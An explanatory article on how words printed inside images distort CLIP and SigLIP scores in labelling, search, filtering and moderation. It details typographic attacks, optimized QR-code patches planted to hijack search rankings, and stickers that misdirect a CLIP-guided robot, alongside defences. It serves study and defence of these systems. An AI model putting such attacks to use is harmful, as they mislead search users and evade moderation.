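# Misleading text inside images in search, filtering and labelling systems built on CLIP

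## How CLIP compares images with text, and what systems do with the score

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and training makes the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. The CLIP score is a single number that measures how closely the two directions agree. Search engines use it to sort images, and dataset builders use it to remove badly captioned ones. Other programs use CLIP to label, moderate or generate images. Open reproductions of the model are called OpenCLIP.

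In-image text, meaning any words visible in the image, also changes the score. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat that CLIP labels a goose once the word "Goose" is placed across the picture. Adding text to mislead the model in this way is called a typographic attack, which Goh and colleagues described in 2021. Most in-image text, such as book titles, watermarks and shop signs, isn't meant to mislead CLIP, but it can change the score too.

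### Training on pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Write f(x) for the vector that the image encoder gives to an image x, and g(t) for the vector that the text encoder gives to a text t. The CLIP score is their cosine similarity:

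s(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Scores can range from −1 to 1, but those for real pairs fall in a narrow band. *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026) reports an average of 0.317 for matching images and captions, measured with ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. Absolute scores aren't comparable between CLIP models, so a threshold that works for one may be useless for another.

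Training proceeds in batches, and Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time. The program computes the score of every image in the batch with every caption, which makes a grid of more than a billion scores. Only 32,768 of them belong to real pairs. The contrastive loss then treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the batch's captions as the options. A softmax turns the image's scores into probabilities, and the loss is large when the true caption gets a low one. For image i this is

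−log [ exp(α s(xᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(α s(xᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

where α is a scale that the model learns and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The same calculation runs the other way, with each caption as the question and the images as options, and the final loss averages the two. Lowering it pulls matching pairs together and pushes all the other pairings apart.

Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. Training it to predict only which whole caption belongs to which image was far more efficient. For this easier task, the model does not have to account for every object in the image or every word in the caption. It can use any cue that distinguishes the right caption from the others in the batch.

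### Why the training rewards reading

A printed word is often the best cue for matching an image to its caption. Suppose a training batch contains the cover of a cookery book, and the caption repeats the title. Hardly any of the other 32,767 captions will contain those words, so the image encoder can match the pair by mapping the printed letters to the direction the text encoder gives the title, without learning what the food looks like.

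Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) argue in *T-MARS* that when text is the only thing in an image that relates to the caption, the model has to learn optical character recognition to reduce the loss. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, define a parrot caption as one that repeats at least one word printed in its image. They count such captions in about a third of the pairs in LAION-2B, a public web collection of two billion pairs on which many OpenCLIP models train.

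OpenAI never published the 400 million pairs it trained CLIP on, so for the original model the argument rests partly on analogy with LAION. The model's behaviour fits the argument well enough. Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP does well on digitally rendered text, which was common in its training data, but reaches only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression on the raw pixels does better. When they searched the training data for images resembling MNIST digits, they found almost none. CLIP is therefore best at reading the kind of lettering that people put on web pictures, though it can also read some handwriting. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) misled CLIP models with images of objects beside handwritten sticky notes.

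### Five operations on the embedding

The example below uses a photograph of a dog and a copy of it with the word "pizza" printed across the middle. The images and scores are invented, but the size of the scores is realistic for ViT-B/32.

| Image | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a pizza" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, no text | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Dog with the word "pizza" | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Zero-shot labelling gives an image the label whose text embedding is closest, with no training on those particular labels. The program writes each candidate into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and takes the highest score:

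label(x) = argmaxₖ s(x, tₖ)

The program labels the copy with the printed word as a pizza. The margin is only 0.04, but the program multiplies scores by the scale α before it turns them into probabilities. When α is at its cap of 100, a gap of 0.04 becomes odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the program outputs "pizza, 98%". Westerhoff and colleagues give the example of a clock beside a note that reads "taxi", to which a model assigns 87.6% taxi and 12.4% clock. At the same scale, a gap of about 0.02 would produce that split. A high percentage from a zero-shot labeller is therefore weak evidence that the scores were far apart.

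In search the text is fixed and the images compete. For a query q the engine sorts its collection:

order x₁, …, xₙ by s(xᵢ, q), highest first

A search for "pizza" now returns the dog photo ahead of every real pizza that scores below 0.29, and a search for "dog" ranks it lower than before. Search engines usually compute image embeddings in advance. The product search in *Beyond Text* (2026) encodes its images offline and runs only CLIP's text encoder when a query arrives, which lets it answer roughly 2,000 queries a second on ordinary processors. Because the embedding is stored, a word printed in an image affects how that image scores on every later query.

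Filtering looks at one image and one caption at a time:

keep (x, t) if s(x, t) ≥ θ

The filter for LAION-2B used a threshold θ of 0.28 on scores from OpenAI's model. It would keep the plain photograph with the caption "a photo of a dog", which scores 0.29. Printing "pizza" on the photograph lowers that score to 0.25, so the filter discards the pair even though the caption is true. The score for the false caption "a photo of a pizza" rises from 0.17 to 0.29, so the filter keeps that pair instead.

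A moderation classifier may have no sentence to compare at all. It takes the image embedding as input and applies weights w and an offset b that it has learned from labelled examples:

flag x if w · f(x) + b > 0

Say the printed word shifts the embedding by a vector δ. The classifier's output then shifts by w · δ. On an imaginary site that bans food advertising, the weights probably point in much the same direction as the shift, and the classifier flags a harmless dog: a false alarm. On a site that bans pictures of pets, the word may move the embedding far enough from other dogs for the picture to pass, which is a miss. If w and δ are at right angles, nothing happens. So the damage depends on the classifier as well as on CLIP, and a result for one moderation task does not transfer automatically to another. (Some systems replace the learned weights with a set of similarity thresholds against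 embeddings of forbidden concepts. The same reasoning applies to them.)

Generation runs the comparison backwards. In CLIP guidance a program holds the prompt fixed and changes the image in small steps of size η, each in the direction that raises the score fastest:

x ← x + η ∇ₓ s(x, t)

An image's score for the prompt "a photo of a pizza" can be raised in at least two ways, by adding crust and cheese or by adding the letters of the word, and the score doesn't show which was used. If the prompt is "a photo of a dog" and the starting image is the printed copy, blurring out the letters raises the score by up to 0.04 on the invented figures.

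### Text that agrees, text that is unrelated, text that contradicts

Text in an image can contradict what the picture shows, as the word "pizza" does on a picture of a dog. It can also agree with the picture. Maini and colleagues give the example of a wine bottle with the word "vintage" on it and the caption "vintage wine". Agreeing text seldom causes a wrong label, because the word and the object both support the correct one. It can still raise the score above what the picture alone would get, which matters when a filter uses that score.

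The remaining case is unrelated text, such as a website's name in the corner of a holiday photograph. Maini and colleagues sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and found that 9.8% had a picture that matched the caption plus random text of this kind. Such text can lower a pair's score, as Lin and colleagues found LAION pairs whose score rose after they removed the text. Maini and colleagues had expected a model to disregard it because it does not help match the image with its caption, which is a reasonable guess about training but does not hold for every image.

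CLIP's score compares the whole image, including any words printed in it, with a separate piece of text such as a label, query or caption. Printing "pizza" on a photo of a dog raises the score for "pizza" and lowers it for "dog", but would probably matter little to a search for "lighthouse". Whether the higher "pizza" score is an error depends on what the picture shows, which can't be determined from the score alone.

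Lin and colleagues measured how in-image text affects the match between images and their own captions. With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, LAION images containing text had an average score of 0.336, and images without text averaged 0.322. This small difference could reflect different kinds of picture, so removing the text is a better test. When they painted over all the text in the first group, the average fell to 0.297. Almost any alteration would tend to lower these scores, because the pairs had already passed a filter based on an OpenAI CLIP score. As a control, they instead painted over areas matching where text appeared in other images. That lowered the average only to 0.326, so most of the fall to 0.297 comes from the loss of the words.

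### CLIP-type encoders in 2025 and 2026

Much current work still uses the original CLIP model, despite its age. DataComp, a competition in choosing training data, has a published baseline that keeps the 30% of image-text pairs with the highest CLIP scores, and *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses that baseline to judge filters written by an AI agent. *BlendFusion* (2026), a pipeline that makes synthetic training images, includes an optional step that drops images with low CLIP scores. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) relies on the model's sensitivity to text to detect watermarks, comparing each image with prompts such as "a photo with text overlay".

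*From Pixels to Purchase* (2026) describes a home-goods search engine that uses a fine-tuned OpenCLIP model to encode more than 200 million catalogue images. The engine compares images with other images and takes no text query, but its stored vectors come from the same kind of encoder that CLIP text search uses. The photo manager Immich offers CLIP search over a personal library.

Many newer systems have moved to SigLIP 2, a family of encoders from Google DeepMind. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, replace the multiple-choice loss with a yes-or-no decision about whether each pairing of an image and a text in the batch is a match. Their training data come from a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. This loss still rewards recognising text in images, because a word that appears in both the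 image and the alt-text helps identify a match. The training may even strengthen this effect, because it adds a captioning task, which earlier work had found to improve text recognition. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) names SigLIP alongside CLIP as vulnerable to typographic attacks.

SigLIP 2 is also now a common image encoder for language models that accept images. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses the SigLIP 2 architecture and starts from its official weights. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks SigLIP 2 encoders in the top nine places. These systems pass the encoder's features to the language model instead of relying on a CLIP score, so text in an image affects the answer in a different way. Immich's *CLIP* collection of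 search models now includes SigLIP 2 as well.

CLIP's most recent successors are multimodal embedding models, which developers build from large language models. They handle video, documents and mixtures of text and images as well as single pictures. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) found that multimodal language models without retrieval training do worse at zero-shot retrieval than CLIP and SigLIP 2. Developers therefore add contrastive training much like CLIP's. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe a Google model trained to separate true matches from the other items in its batch by cosine similarity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, also begin with contrastive training and measure relevance by cosine similarity. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) reports that WeChat uses a model of this general type for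 search and recommendations.

These models are designed to read text in images. Li and colleagues include training queries that refer to the text inside an image. Shanbhogue and colleagues test their model on ViDoRe V2, a benchmark for finding document pages, where it scores 64.9 against 28.9 for Google's older embedding model. This ability is useful for searching scanned invoices, but a search for photographs of pizza can return images that only contain the word. Qwen3-VL-Embedding accepts a written instruction along with each input, so an operator could in principle specify whether to match an image's text or what it depicts. The default instruction, "Represent the user's input", doesn't specify either.

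## Zero-shot labelling: how a written word competes with the object shown

A printed word causes an error in zero-shot labelling when it raises a wrong label's score above the right label's. This can happen only if the image encoder can read. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. But reading can mean recognising a word's letters or connecting the word with the thing it names, and a model could do one without the other.

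### Meaning and spelling

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether CLIP's image encoder alone, without the text encoder, matches written words to photographs of what they name. They rendered each class name as plain text on a white background, encoded it as an image, and found the word picture closest to each photograph. A photograph of a playground counted as correct if the closest word picture was "playground". Their ViT-B/32 model matched 15.58% of the photographs correctly in Places365, which has 365 scene categories, and 10.58% in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Random guessing would match 0.27% and 0.1%.

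The embedding of a written word therefore partly reflects the word's meaning, but the link is weak. When the text encoder supplied the class names in the ordinary way, the same model reached 37.25% on Places365 and 56.72% on ImageNet. Some matches may not involve meaning at all, because a photograph of a bakery can include a sign that reads "bakery", which would match the letters in the picture of the word. The experiment doesn't separate these matches from the rest.

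To test spelling, Materzyńska and colleagues made pictures of 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters. Choosing among all 20,000, the model found the right text for a picture 61.77% of the time and the right picture for a text 79.19% of the time. A random string has no meaning and probably never appeared in a training caption, so the model must be matching the letters. It scored higher on real words, at 76.38% and 91.46%, which suggests that familiarity with whole words also helps.

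They also printed real words on photographs and searched some 20,000 plain photographs for the closest match to each altered one. The original came first about 90% of the time. A search through pictures of words found the printed word about 99% of the time. The embedding of the altered photograph therefore still holds information about both the object and the word. Whether the object or the word determines the label depends on how each scores against the labels on the list.

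### How a small shift becomes a confident error

With the scale α at its cap of 100, the odds between any two labels a and b are

P(a) / P(b) = exp(100 · [s(x, a) − s(x, b)])

Only the difference between the two scores matters:

| Lead of the higher score | Odds | Probability if there are only two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.03 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

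Suppose a photograph of a mug scores 0.29 for "mug" and 0.24 for "bowl". The odds are 148 to 1 for the correct label. Someone then prints "bowl" on the mug, which raises the score for "bowl" to 0.27 and lowers the score for "mug" to 0.24. Neither score changed by more than 0.05, but the odds are now 20 to 1 for the wrong label. In general, if the right label initially leads by m, and the word raises the wrong label's score by u and lowers the right label's score by v, the label flips when u + v is greater than m.

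The mug's scores are invented, but measured ones are similar. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) scored objects in a simulated home against the name of the item that a robot had to fetch. Wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the right one between 0.28 and 0.30, so only about 0.03 separated the right object from the most similar wrong one. A sticker with the item's name on it scored in the same range as the right object.

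The percentage also depends on how many labels there are. If the top label scores 0.27 and the only other label scores 0.24, the top label gets 95%. Adding 998 labels that all score 0.20 lowers that to 51%, because each new label gets very little probability but together they get almost half. The top label is still 20 times as probable as the runner-up. Percentages from a list of two labels therefore can't be compared with percentages from a list of a thousand.

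Printed text can make a wrong label look more certain than a right one. In an example from Goh and colleagues, a CLIP-based classifier correctly labels a chihuahua with a probability of only 17.5%, because several other small dogs are close behind. When the word "pizza" is printed over the photograph eight times, the label "pizza" gets 83.7% and the next most likely label, "pretzel", gets 2%. ImageNet has far fewer categories that resemble a pizza than categories that resemble a chihuahua.

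### Which words can change the label

In the best-known typographic attack, CLIP labels a Granny Smith apple an iPod with near certainty when a piece of paper reading "iPod" is taped to it. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, objected to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod, because the test allows only a single class name and "an apple with a piece of paper saying iPod" isn't among the choices. Gwern Branwen replied with demonstrations in which better-worded labels made such errors much rarer, and Shah took this as support for his objection.

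The searches by Materzyńska and colleagues also support it, since the original photograph remained easy to find after they printed a word on it. However, better labels help only when the operator can guess which words will appear. With 1,000 classes, covering every pairing of an object with a note naming a different class would take 999,000 additional labels.

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, measured how much the label list matters. They printed each of 150 words across the centre of each of 274 photographs, in red letters with a white border, which gave 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories and 138 named specific ones. They then had CLIP's ViT-B/32 model choose a label from either the broad or the specific list, and counted how often its choice differed from its choice for the plain photograph.

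| Printed word | Choosing among 12 broad labels | Choosing among 138 specific labels |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 92.77% | 41.24% |
| Specific category | 28.29% | 73.97% |

The label changed for most images when the printed word was on the list, and for 28% to 41% of them when it wasn't. Some of the new labels were related to the printed word, which would be expected if the word "dog" also raises the score for "animal". Others may have appeared simply because the red letters cover part of the object. The count includes any change of label, and in a list of 138 labels a slight disturbance can be enough to push a close competitor into first place.

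Printed text can be very effective at changing an image's label even when it is only related to the new label. Goh and colleagues printed short texts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. "Trash" changed the label to "waste container" in 95.4% of them, "shark" to "great white shark" in 62.2%, "meow" to "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and "$$$" to "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The letters altered only 7% to 8% of the pixels. OpenAI traces the piggy bank result to a single unit in the network that responds both to piggy banks and to dollar signs.

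These rates come from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features, so the rates for a zero-shot labeller might differ. Goh and colleagues also searched for effective words, either by inspecting the network's units or by trying short class names, so an ordinary word on an ordinary picture would probably cause fewer errors.

Text that doesn't name any of the labels can still greatly reduce accuracy. When Materzyńska and colleagues printed an arbitrary, often nonsensical string on each ImageNet photograph, accuracy fell from 56.72% to 33.04%. Few of these strings can have matched a class name, so the text presumably lowered the correct label's score until another label overtook it. Part of the loss must come from the letters hiding the object, but probably not all. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, CLIP lost more accuracy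 than standard image classifiers on versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with added text. The added text hid the same part of the picture from both, so the difference suggests that CLIP was also reading the text.

Lemesle and colleagues found no sign that a printed word changes the label more easily when it is related to the object shown. The flip condition suggests that it should, because a label that already scores fairly high for the plain picture has a smaller gap to close. "Bowl" should therefore work better on a mug than "lighthouse" does. The study compared the printed word with the label of the plain photograph using Word2Vec, an older model that assigns similar vectors to words with similar uses. The similarities were about the same whether or not the label had changed. Similar spelling made no difference either. People, by contrast, take longer to name a picture when the word on it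 comes from a similar category.

That result is inconclusive because Word2Vec's similarities are not CLIP's scores. Two words can be close in Word2Vec because they occur in the same sentences, even if the things they name look nothing alike. A direct test would use the lead m, measured with CLIP on each photograph before the word is added.

### Error rates on newer encoders

The experiments above mostly used models that OpenAI released in 2021. In November 2026 Liu and colleagues published results for five OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B, ranging in size from ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14. On clean photographs from 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100), the five averaged 81.5%. On four sets of images with misleading text, they averaged between 45.6% and 57.7%.

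The image sets differ in their objects and labels, so subtracting one figure from another gives only a rough estimate of the effect of the added words. The 57.7% is the fairest figure to compare with the result on clean photographs, because its images also derive from a version of ImageNet-100. Liu and colleagues had an image-editing model add the words as part of the scene, for example a neon sign reading "cauliflower" in a picture of a boar. The drop from clean photographs is about 24 percentage points, close to the average of 26 points that Westerhoff and colleagues found on their SCAM photographs.

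The 45.6% comes from photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues collected in 2022, which show 20 kinds of object with eight misleading words. OpenAI's model scored 49.4% on the same photographs. The two evaluations may differ in details like the wording of the labels, but these results provide no evidence that more training data or a larger encoder solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested three families of language models that accept images, using 3,166 multiple-choice questions at each level of difficulty. Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP encoder, was more sensitive to misleading text than Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5. A language model processes the encoder's output before it answers, so this ranking may depend as much on the language models as on their encoders.

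### Correct text and inflated accuracy

A written word can also raise the score of the right label. Fort tested this in a March 2021 blog post, *Pixels still beat text*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. CLIP labelled 87.37% of the 10,000 test images correctly with no training on them. Fort then handwrote the ten class names on paper and pasted an image of the correct name over each picture. With the names added, CLIP labelled every picture correctly, including a frog it had previously labelled as a bird.

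But text doesn't always override the rest of the image. Fort next made tiny pixel changes, calculated to push the image towards a different class, and these easily overrode the sticker's text. When Fort confined changes of the same size to the sticker, they often failed, and CLIP could still read the word. Its reading was harder to disrupt than its recognition of the rest of the picture, although the sticker's small area may partly explain this.

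The sticker test has an awkward consequence for anyone who measures accuracy on photographs with text in them. Suppose a share p of the test images carry their correct label in writing, and the model always gets those right. If it gets 87.37% of the others right, its measured accuracy is

0.8737 · (1 − p) + p

With p at 20% this comes to 89.9%. Another model that recognises 89% of objects and ignores text would score slightly lower, though it would be the better choice for pictures without writing. Product photographs are an obvious case, because the package often names its contents. Testers can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for images with and without text.

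Text can help in this way without anyone planning it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that CLIP judged two photographs of garbage trucks to be similar partly because both had a printed logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn from images without captions, relied on the truck instead. When the researchers put a logo on every image in the truck data, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. So the logo was a useful clue only while it appeared on some kinds of truck and not on others.

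### Errors in automatic annotation

An operator with a million unlabelled photographs may let CLIP annotate them and check only a sample. Operators commonly keep only labels above a certain probability, but this prevents few of the errors caused by text. With two labels, a cut-off of 90% requires a lead of 0.022 in cosine similarity. The mug with "bowl" printed on it would pass at 95%.

These errors also concentrate in particular classes. In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 photographs, CLIP correctly labels all 1,000 teapots, but it also labels as teapots 250 of the 500 photographs that show boxes and posters with the word "teapot" on them. Overall accuracy falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, but one in five of the 1,250 images labelled "teapot" shows something else. A random check of 200 photographs from the whole collection would most likely find one such error or none,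 whereas a random check of 200 images labelled "teapot" would find about 40.

Once a program has stored a label, later steps usually have no record of why CLIP chose it. In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulated home, for example, a robot builds a map of its surroundings and stores a label in it for each object it sees. If an object's CLIP score for the requested item is at least 0.28, the program marks that object as the item to fetch. The researchers placed a sticker with the item's name near the robot's route, where the robot would see it before the real item. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials. Several times it saw the sticker, explored for a few more seconds, and then came back to collect it based only on the stored label.

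The set-up favoured the attack. The original robot software used a different labeller that doesn't respond to text, and Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to study the problem. They also used only the 59 trials, out of 1,199, in which the robot had completed or nearly completed the task without a sticker. The attack's 68% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often household robots in general would fail. The finding that the wrong label persists is easier to generalise, because it depends only on a program storing CLIP's answer and not checking it again.

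In 37 of the 40 failures, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, a knife partly hid the sticker. The program cuts a rectangle around each object before scoring it, and the rectangle around the knife also included the sticker. CLIP's score for the written name was high enough for the program to give that name to the knife. An annotation program that labels objects from rectangular crops can make the same mistake with a poster behind a person or a shop sign behind a car.

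## Image search: when pictures of the query word outrank pictures of the thing

A search engine compares many pictures with one query, unlike a zero-shot labeller, which compares many labels with one picture. The engine usually encodes its images in advance, as *SORCE* (2025) describes, and ranks them by similarity to the query's vector, q.

Users mostly look at the first page of results, so a few badly ranked images can make a search much less useful. Suppose a collection of 200,000 pictures contains 300 photographs of cats and 40 designs that show only the word "cat". Mislabelling all 40 designs would lower a labeller's accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, but if those designs outscore the photographs in a search for "cat", the first 40 results will contain no photographs of cats.

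### "Cat", "Gat" and a photograph of a cat

*Distillation of CLIP model and other experiments*, a 2021 blog post by the photo-collage app company PicCollage, describes this problem in the company's own search tests. For the query "cat", an image of the word "Cat" and an image of the word "Gat" both scored higher than a photograph of a cat.

The "Gat" result is more surprising. Someone who searches for "cat" might want a picture of the word, but "Gat" shares only two letters and a similar shape with the query. The result fits the finding by Materzyńska and colleagues that CLIP can match pictures of random letter strings to their spelling. It also means that an operator couldn't solve the problem just by removing images whose text exactly matches the query.

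PicCollage describes the preference for matching text as a general tendency, but it gives no rate, and three images are too few to estimate one. The problem was probably easy to notice in PicCollage's material because people decorate collages with a lot of lettering.

One suggestion at the time was to search for "a photo of a cat" instead of "cat". PicCollage doubted that this would help, because it couldn't control what its users typed. An engine could add the extra words itself, but a photograph of a sign that reads "cat" is also a photo. *Highlighting What Matters* (2025) tested rewording queries from "Find me an everyday image that..." to "A photo that...". CLIP's average Recall@1 (the share of queries for which a correct image comes first) barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.8%. Those queries asked about things like the time of day or the number of people, so the result is only weak evidence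 about pictures of words.

### The "textness" correction

PicCollage started from a guess that one direction in CLIP's vector space tracks how much text an image contains and has little to do with the image's subject. To find that direction, the company assembled images with and without text and trained a small classifier to distinguish the two groups by their embeddings. The classifier has no hidden layer, just 512 weights for each of its two answers, plus an offset. PicCollage used the weights for "contains text" as the direction b.

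Before each search, the program adds a multiple s of this direction to the query:

q′ = q + s b

PicCollage tried s at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on searches such as "beach" and "halloween". The higher the value, the more the results favoured images with matching text. The post shows the top ten results for each value as grids of pictures but gives no counts. The values wouldn't carry over to another engine, because the effect of s depends on the lengths of b and q.

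PicCollage also tried adding b to the image vectors, and found that changing the query was "much more effective". It doesn't say why.

### Why changing the query works better

The following explanation is not PicCollage's own, but it follows from the arithmetic. Let q and every stored image vector x have length 1, so that q · x is the ordinary CLIP score. The corrected query then gives

(q + s b) · x = q · x + s (b · x)

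Cosine similarity also divides by the length of q + s b, which is the same for every image and so doesn't affect their order. The term b · x is the classifier's measure of how text-like an image is, so a negative s lowers each image's score in proportion to it. The invented scores below show the effect on four images in a search for "cat".

| Image | CLIP score | Textness b · x | Result at s = −0.5 | Result at s = −1 |
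|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "cat" | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.17 |
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.255 | 0.23 |
| Cat with a printed greeting | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Fox | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.225 | 0.21 |

At −0.5, the plain cat photograph ranks above the picture of the word. But the cat photograph with the greeting falls below the fox, because the correction penalises all text, including text unrelated to the query. At −1, the cat photograph with the greeting ranks last, below even the picture of the word.

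Now suppose the program adds s b to every image vector instead. The dot product with the query becomes

q · (x + s b) = q · x + s (q · b)

The second term doesn't contain x. Every image gains or loses the same amount, and the order stays as it was. Only the next step, in which the program scales the altered vectors back to length 1, can change the ranking. It divides each result by

‖x + s b‖ = √(1 + 2s (b · x) + s² ‖b‖²)

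With a negative s, this length is smaller for images with more text, so dividing by it raises their scores relative to the others. For small s, the effect on the ranking is roughly −s (b · x)(q · x). This effect has the opposite sign from the query correction and is less than a third as strong when CLIP scores are around 0.3. In the example, if b has length 1 and is at right angles to q, setting s to −0.5 increases the word's lead over the plain cat photograph from 0.04 to about 0.05.

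PicCollage's code adds b before it normalises the image vectors, when their lengths may still differ, so its results may not follow this formula exactly. But the formula does account for a large difference between the two methods. Changing the query also takes less computation, because the stored vectors stay the same even if the operator chooses a new s for every search.

*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (2025) applies the same operation to a different property, whether an object is real or a look-alike. It moves a CLIP query along a learned direction that separates the two, then ranks the images again. Changing the wording of the query wasn't enough there either, because even the best prompts often returned real objects and look-alikes mixed together.

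### Ranking experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have printed a false query word on ordinary photographs and measured how far they rose in a text search. The closest experiment used correct text. In *Turning Adversaries into Allies*, Jenq and Shen (2025) printed product titles on shop photographs, both the query photograph and those in the index, and searched for the matching product. The table gives the percentage of image-only searches in which the right product came first.

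| Encoder | Sneakers, plain | Sneakers, with titles | Handbags, plain | Handbags, with titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.9 | 27.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SigLIP | 45.5 | 75.2 | 12.5 | 29.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 12.5 | 23.9 |
| DINOv2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The titles improved results for all three models that learn from images paired with text, but made almost no difference to DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. This suggests the gains come from reading the titles and not from some visual side effect of the lettering. The sneaker index held 139,567 products, so printed text can affect rankings in a fairly large collection.

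The experiment still differs from PicCollage's problem because the text was true and the search compared printed titles with printed titles. Jenq and Shen do give one example that compares an image with typed text. Printing a sneaker's title on its photograph raised the CLIP score between the photograph and that title from 0.1328 to 0.1535. A gain of 0.02 could move an image past many others when scores are close together, but the example doesn't include the photograph's rank.

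Standard search benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the problem, because few of their images contain text. In *StacMR*, Mafla, Rezende and colleagues (2020) report text in 3,338 of the 31,783 images in Flickr30k (about 11%) and 15,844 of the 123,287 in COCO Captions (about 13%). A search engine could do well on both and still return a page of images showing the query word, rather than the thing it names, when someone searches a collection of posters.

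### Images planted in an index

*Towards Making a Trojan-Horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval* (Hu, Chen and Li, 2022) measured how a more technical attack affects ranking. The researchers put a QR code in the corner of each of a set of advertising images from the internet, then adjusted the code's pixels over 300 rounds to bring the images closer to a chosen word, such as "cow", in CLIP's vector space. They represented the word by the average embedding of up to 500 sentences containing it, because users would type whole sentences. A second term in the calculation kept the code close to the original so that phones could still scan it.

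With the original CLIP model on Flickr30k, at least one planted image reached the top ten for 97.2% of the test queries. The same advertisements never reached the top ten without the altered codes. The share of queries with a relevant image in the top ten fell from 94.9% to 52.1%.

The attack worked much better when the codes were optimised against the exact weights of the target model. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Flickr30k and attacked the fine-tuned model. The planted images reached the top ten for 77.1% of queries when they optimised the codes against the fine-tuned weights, and for 18.5% when they used the original weights. The Flickr30k test set has only 1,000 images, and planted images would have more competition in a large collection. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) studies a related attack that starts from a white canvas and edits its pixels to match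 a target caption.

A plain printed word needs no access to the model and no optimisation. It probably also transfers better between models than a planted patch, since misleading words worked on encoders from several developers in the labelling experiments. But people can see the word and text-recognition software can read it, whereas an altered QR code looks like any other. Nobody yet knows which would rank higher, because the planted-patch study didn't include printed words.

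### Searches for the words themselves

Sometimes the text is what the user is looking for. In a search for a photograph of a particular restaurant, a slide about a merger or a bottle of a certain brand, the writing may be the only thing that distinguishes the right image from similar ones. *Beyond Cropped Regions* (2025) traces scene-text retrieval, the task of finding images that contain a given word, back to 2013. It also notes that CLIP tends to favour prominent objects, which is a drawback when the word is on a small sign.

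Mafla and colleagues studied searches in which text is only part of the description. They collected 10,683 COCO photographs with legible English text, each with five captions by people who hadn't been told to mention the text. In 1,738 of the photographs, about 16%, at least one caption shared a word with the text in the picture. For the rest, the text was at best an indirect clue. Mafla and colleagues concluded that the importance of scene text depends on the query and that search systems should use it selectively.

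Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2022) warn in *ViSTA* that simply adding scene text to a search model can make it worse on images without any. Their model has one encoder for the picture and another for the words that text recognition finds in it. The two exchange information only through a shared "fusion token". The model uses the fusion token's vector to match images that contain text, and the vector from the picture alone to match those that don't. This handles missing text, but the choice depends on the image and not on what the user wants, so the model would still use the fusion token's vector for a picture of the word "cat" when the user wants a picture of the animal.

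Document search depends much more on reading text in images than photo search does. In *Any Information Is Just Worth One Single Screenshot*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval of screenshots of news pages, products, papers, charts and slides. The table shows Recall@1 for text queries.

| System | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Large | 18.9% |
| CLIP-Large after training on screenshots | 36.0% |
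| Text recognition, then keyword search (BM25) | 40.7% |
| Text recognition, then text embeddings (BGE) | 45.7% |
| ColPali, built for document pages | 61.7% |
| UniSE, a multimodal language model trained on screenshots | 69.6% |

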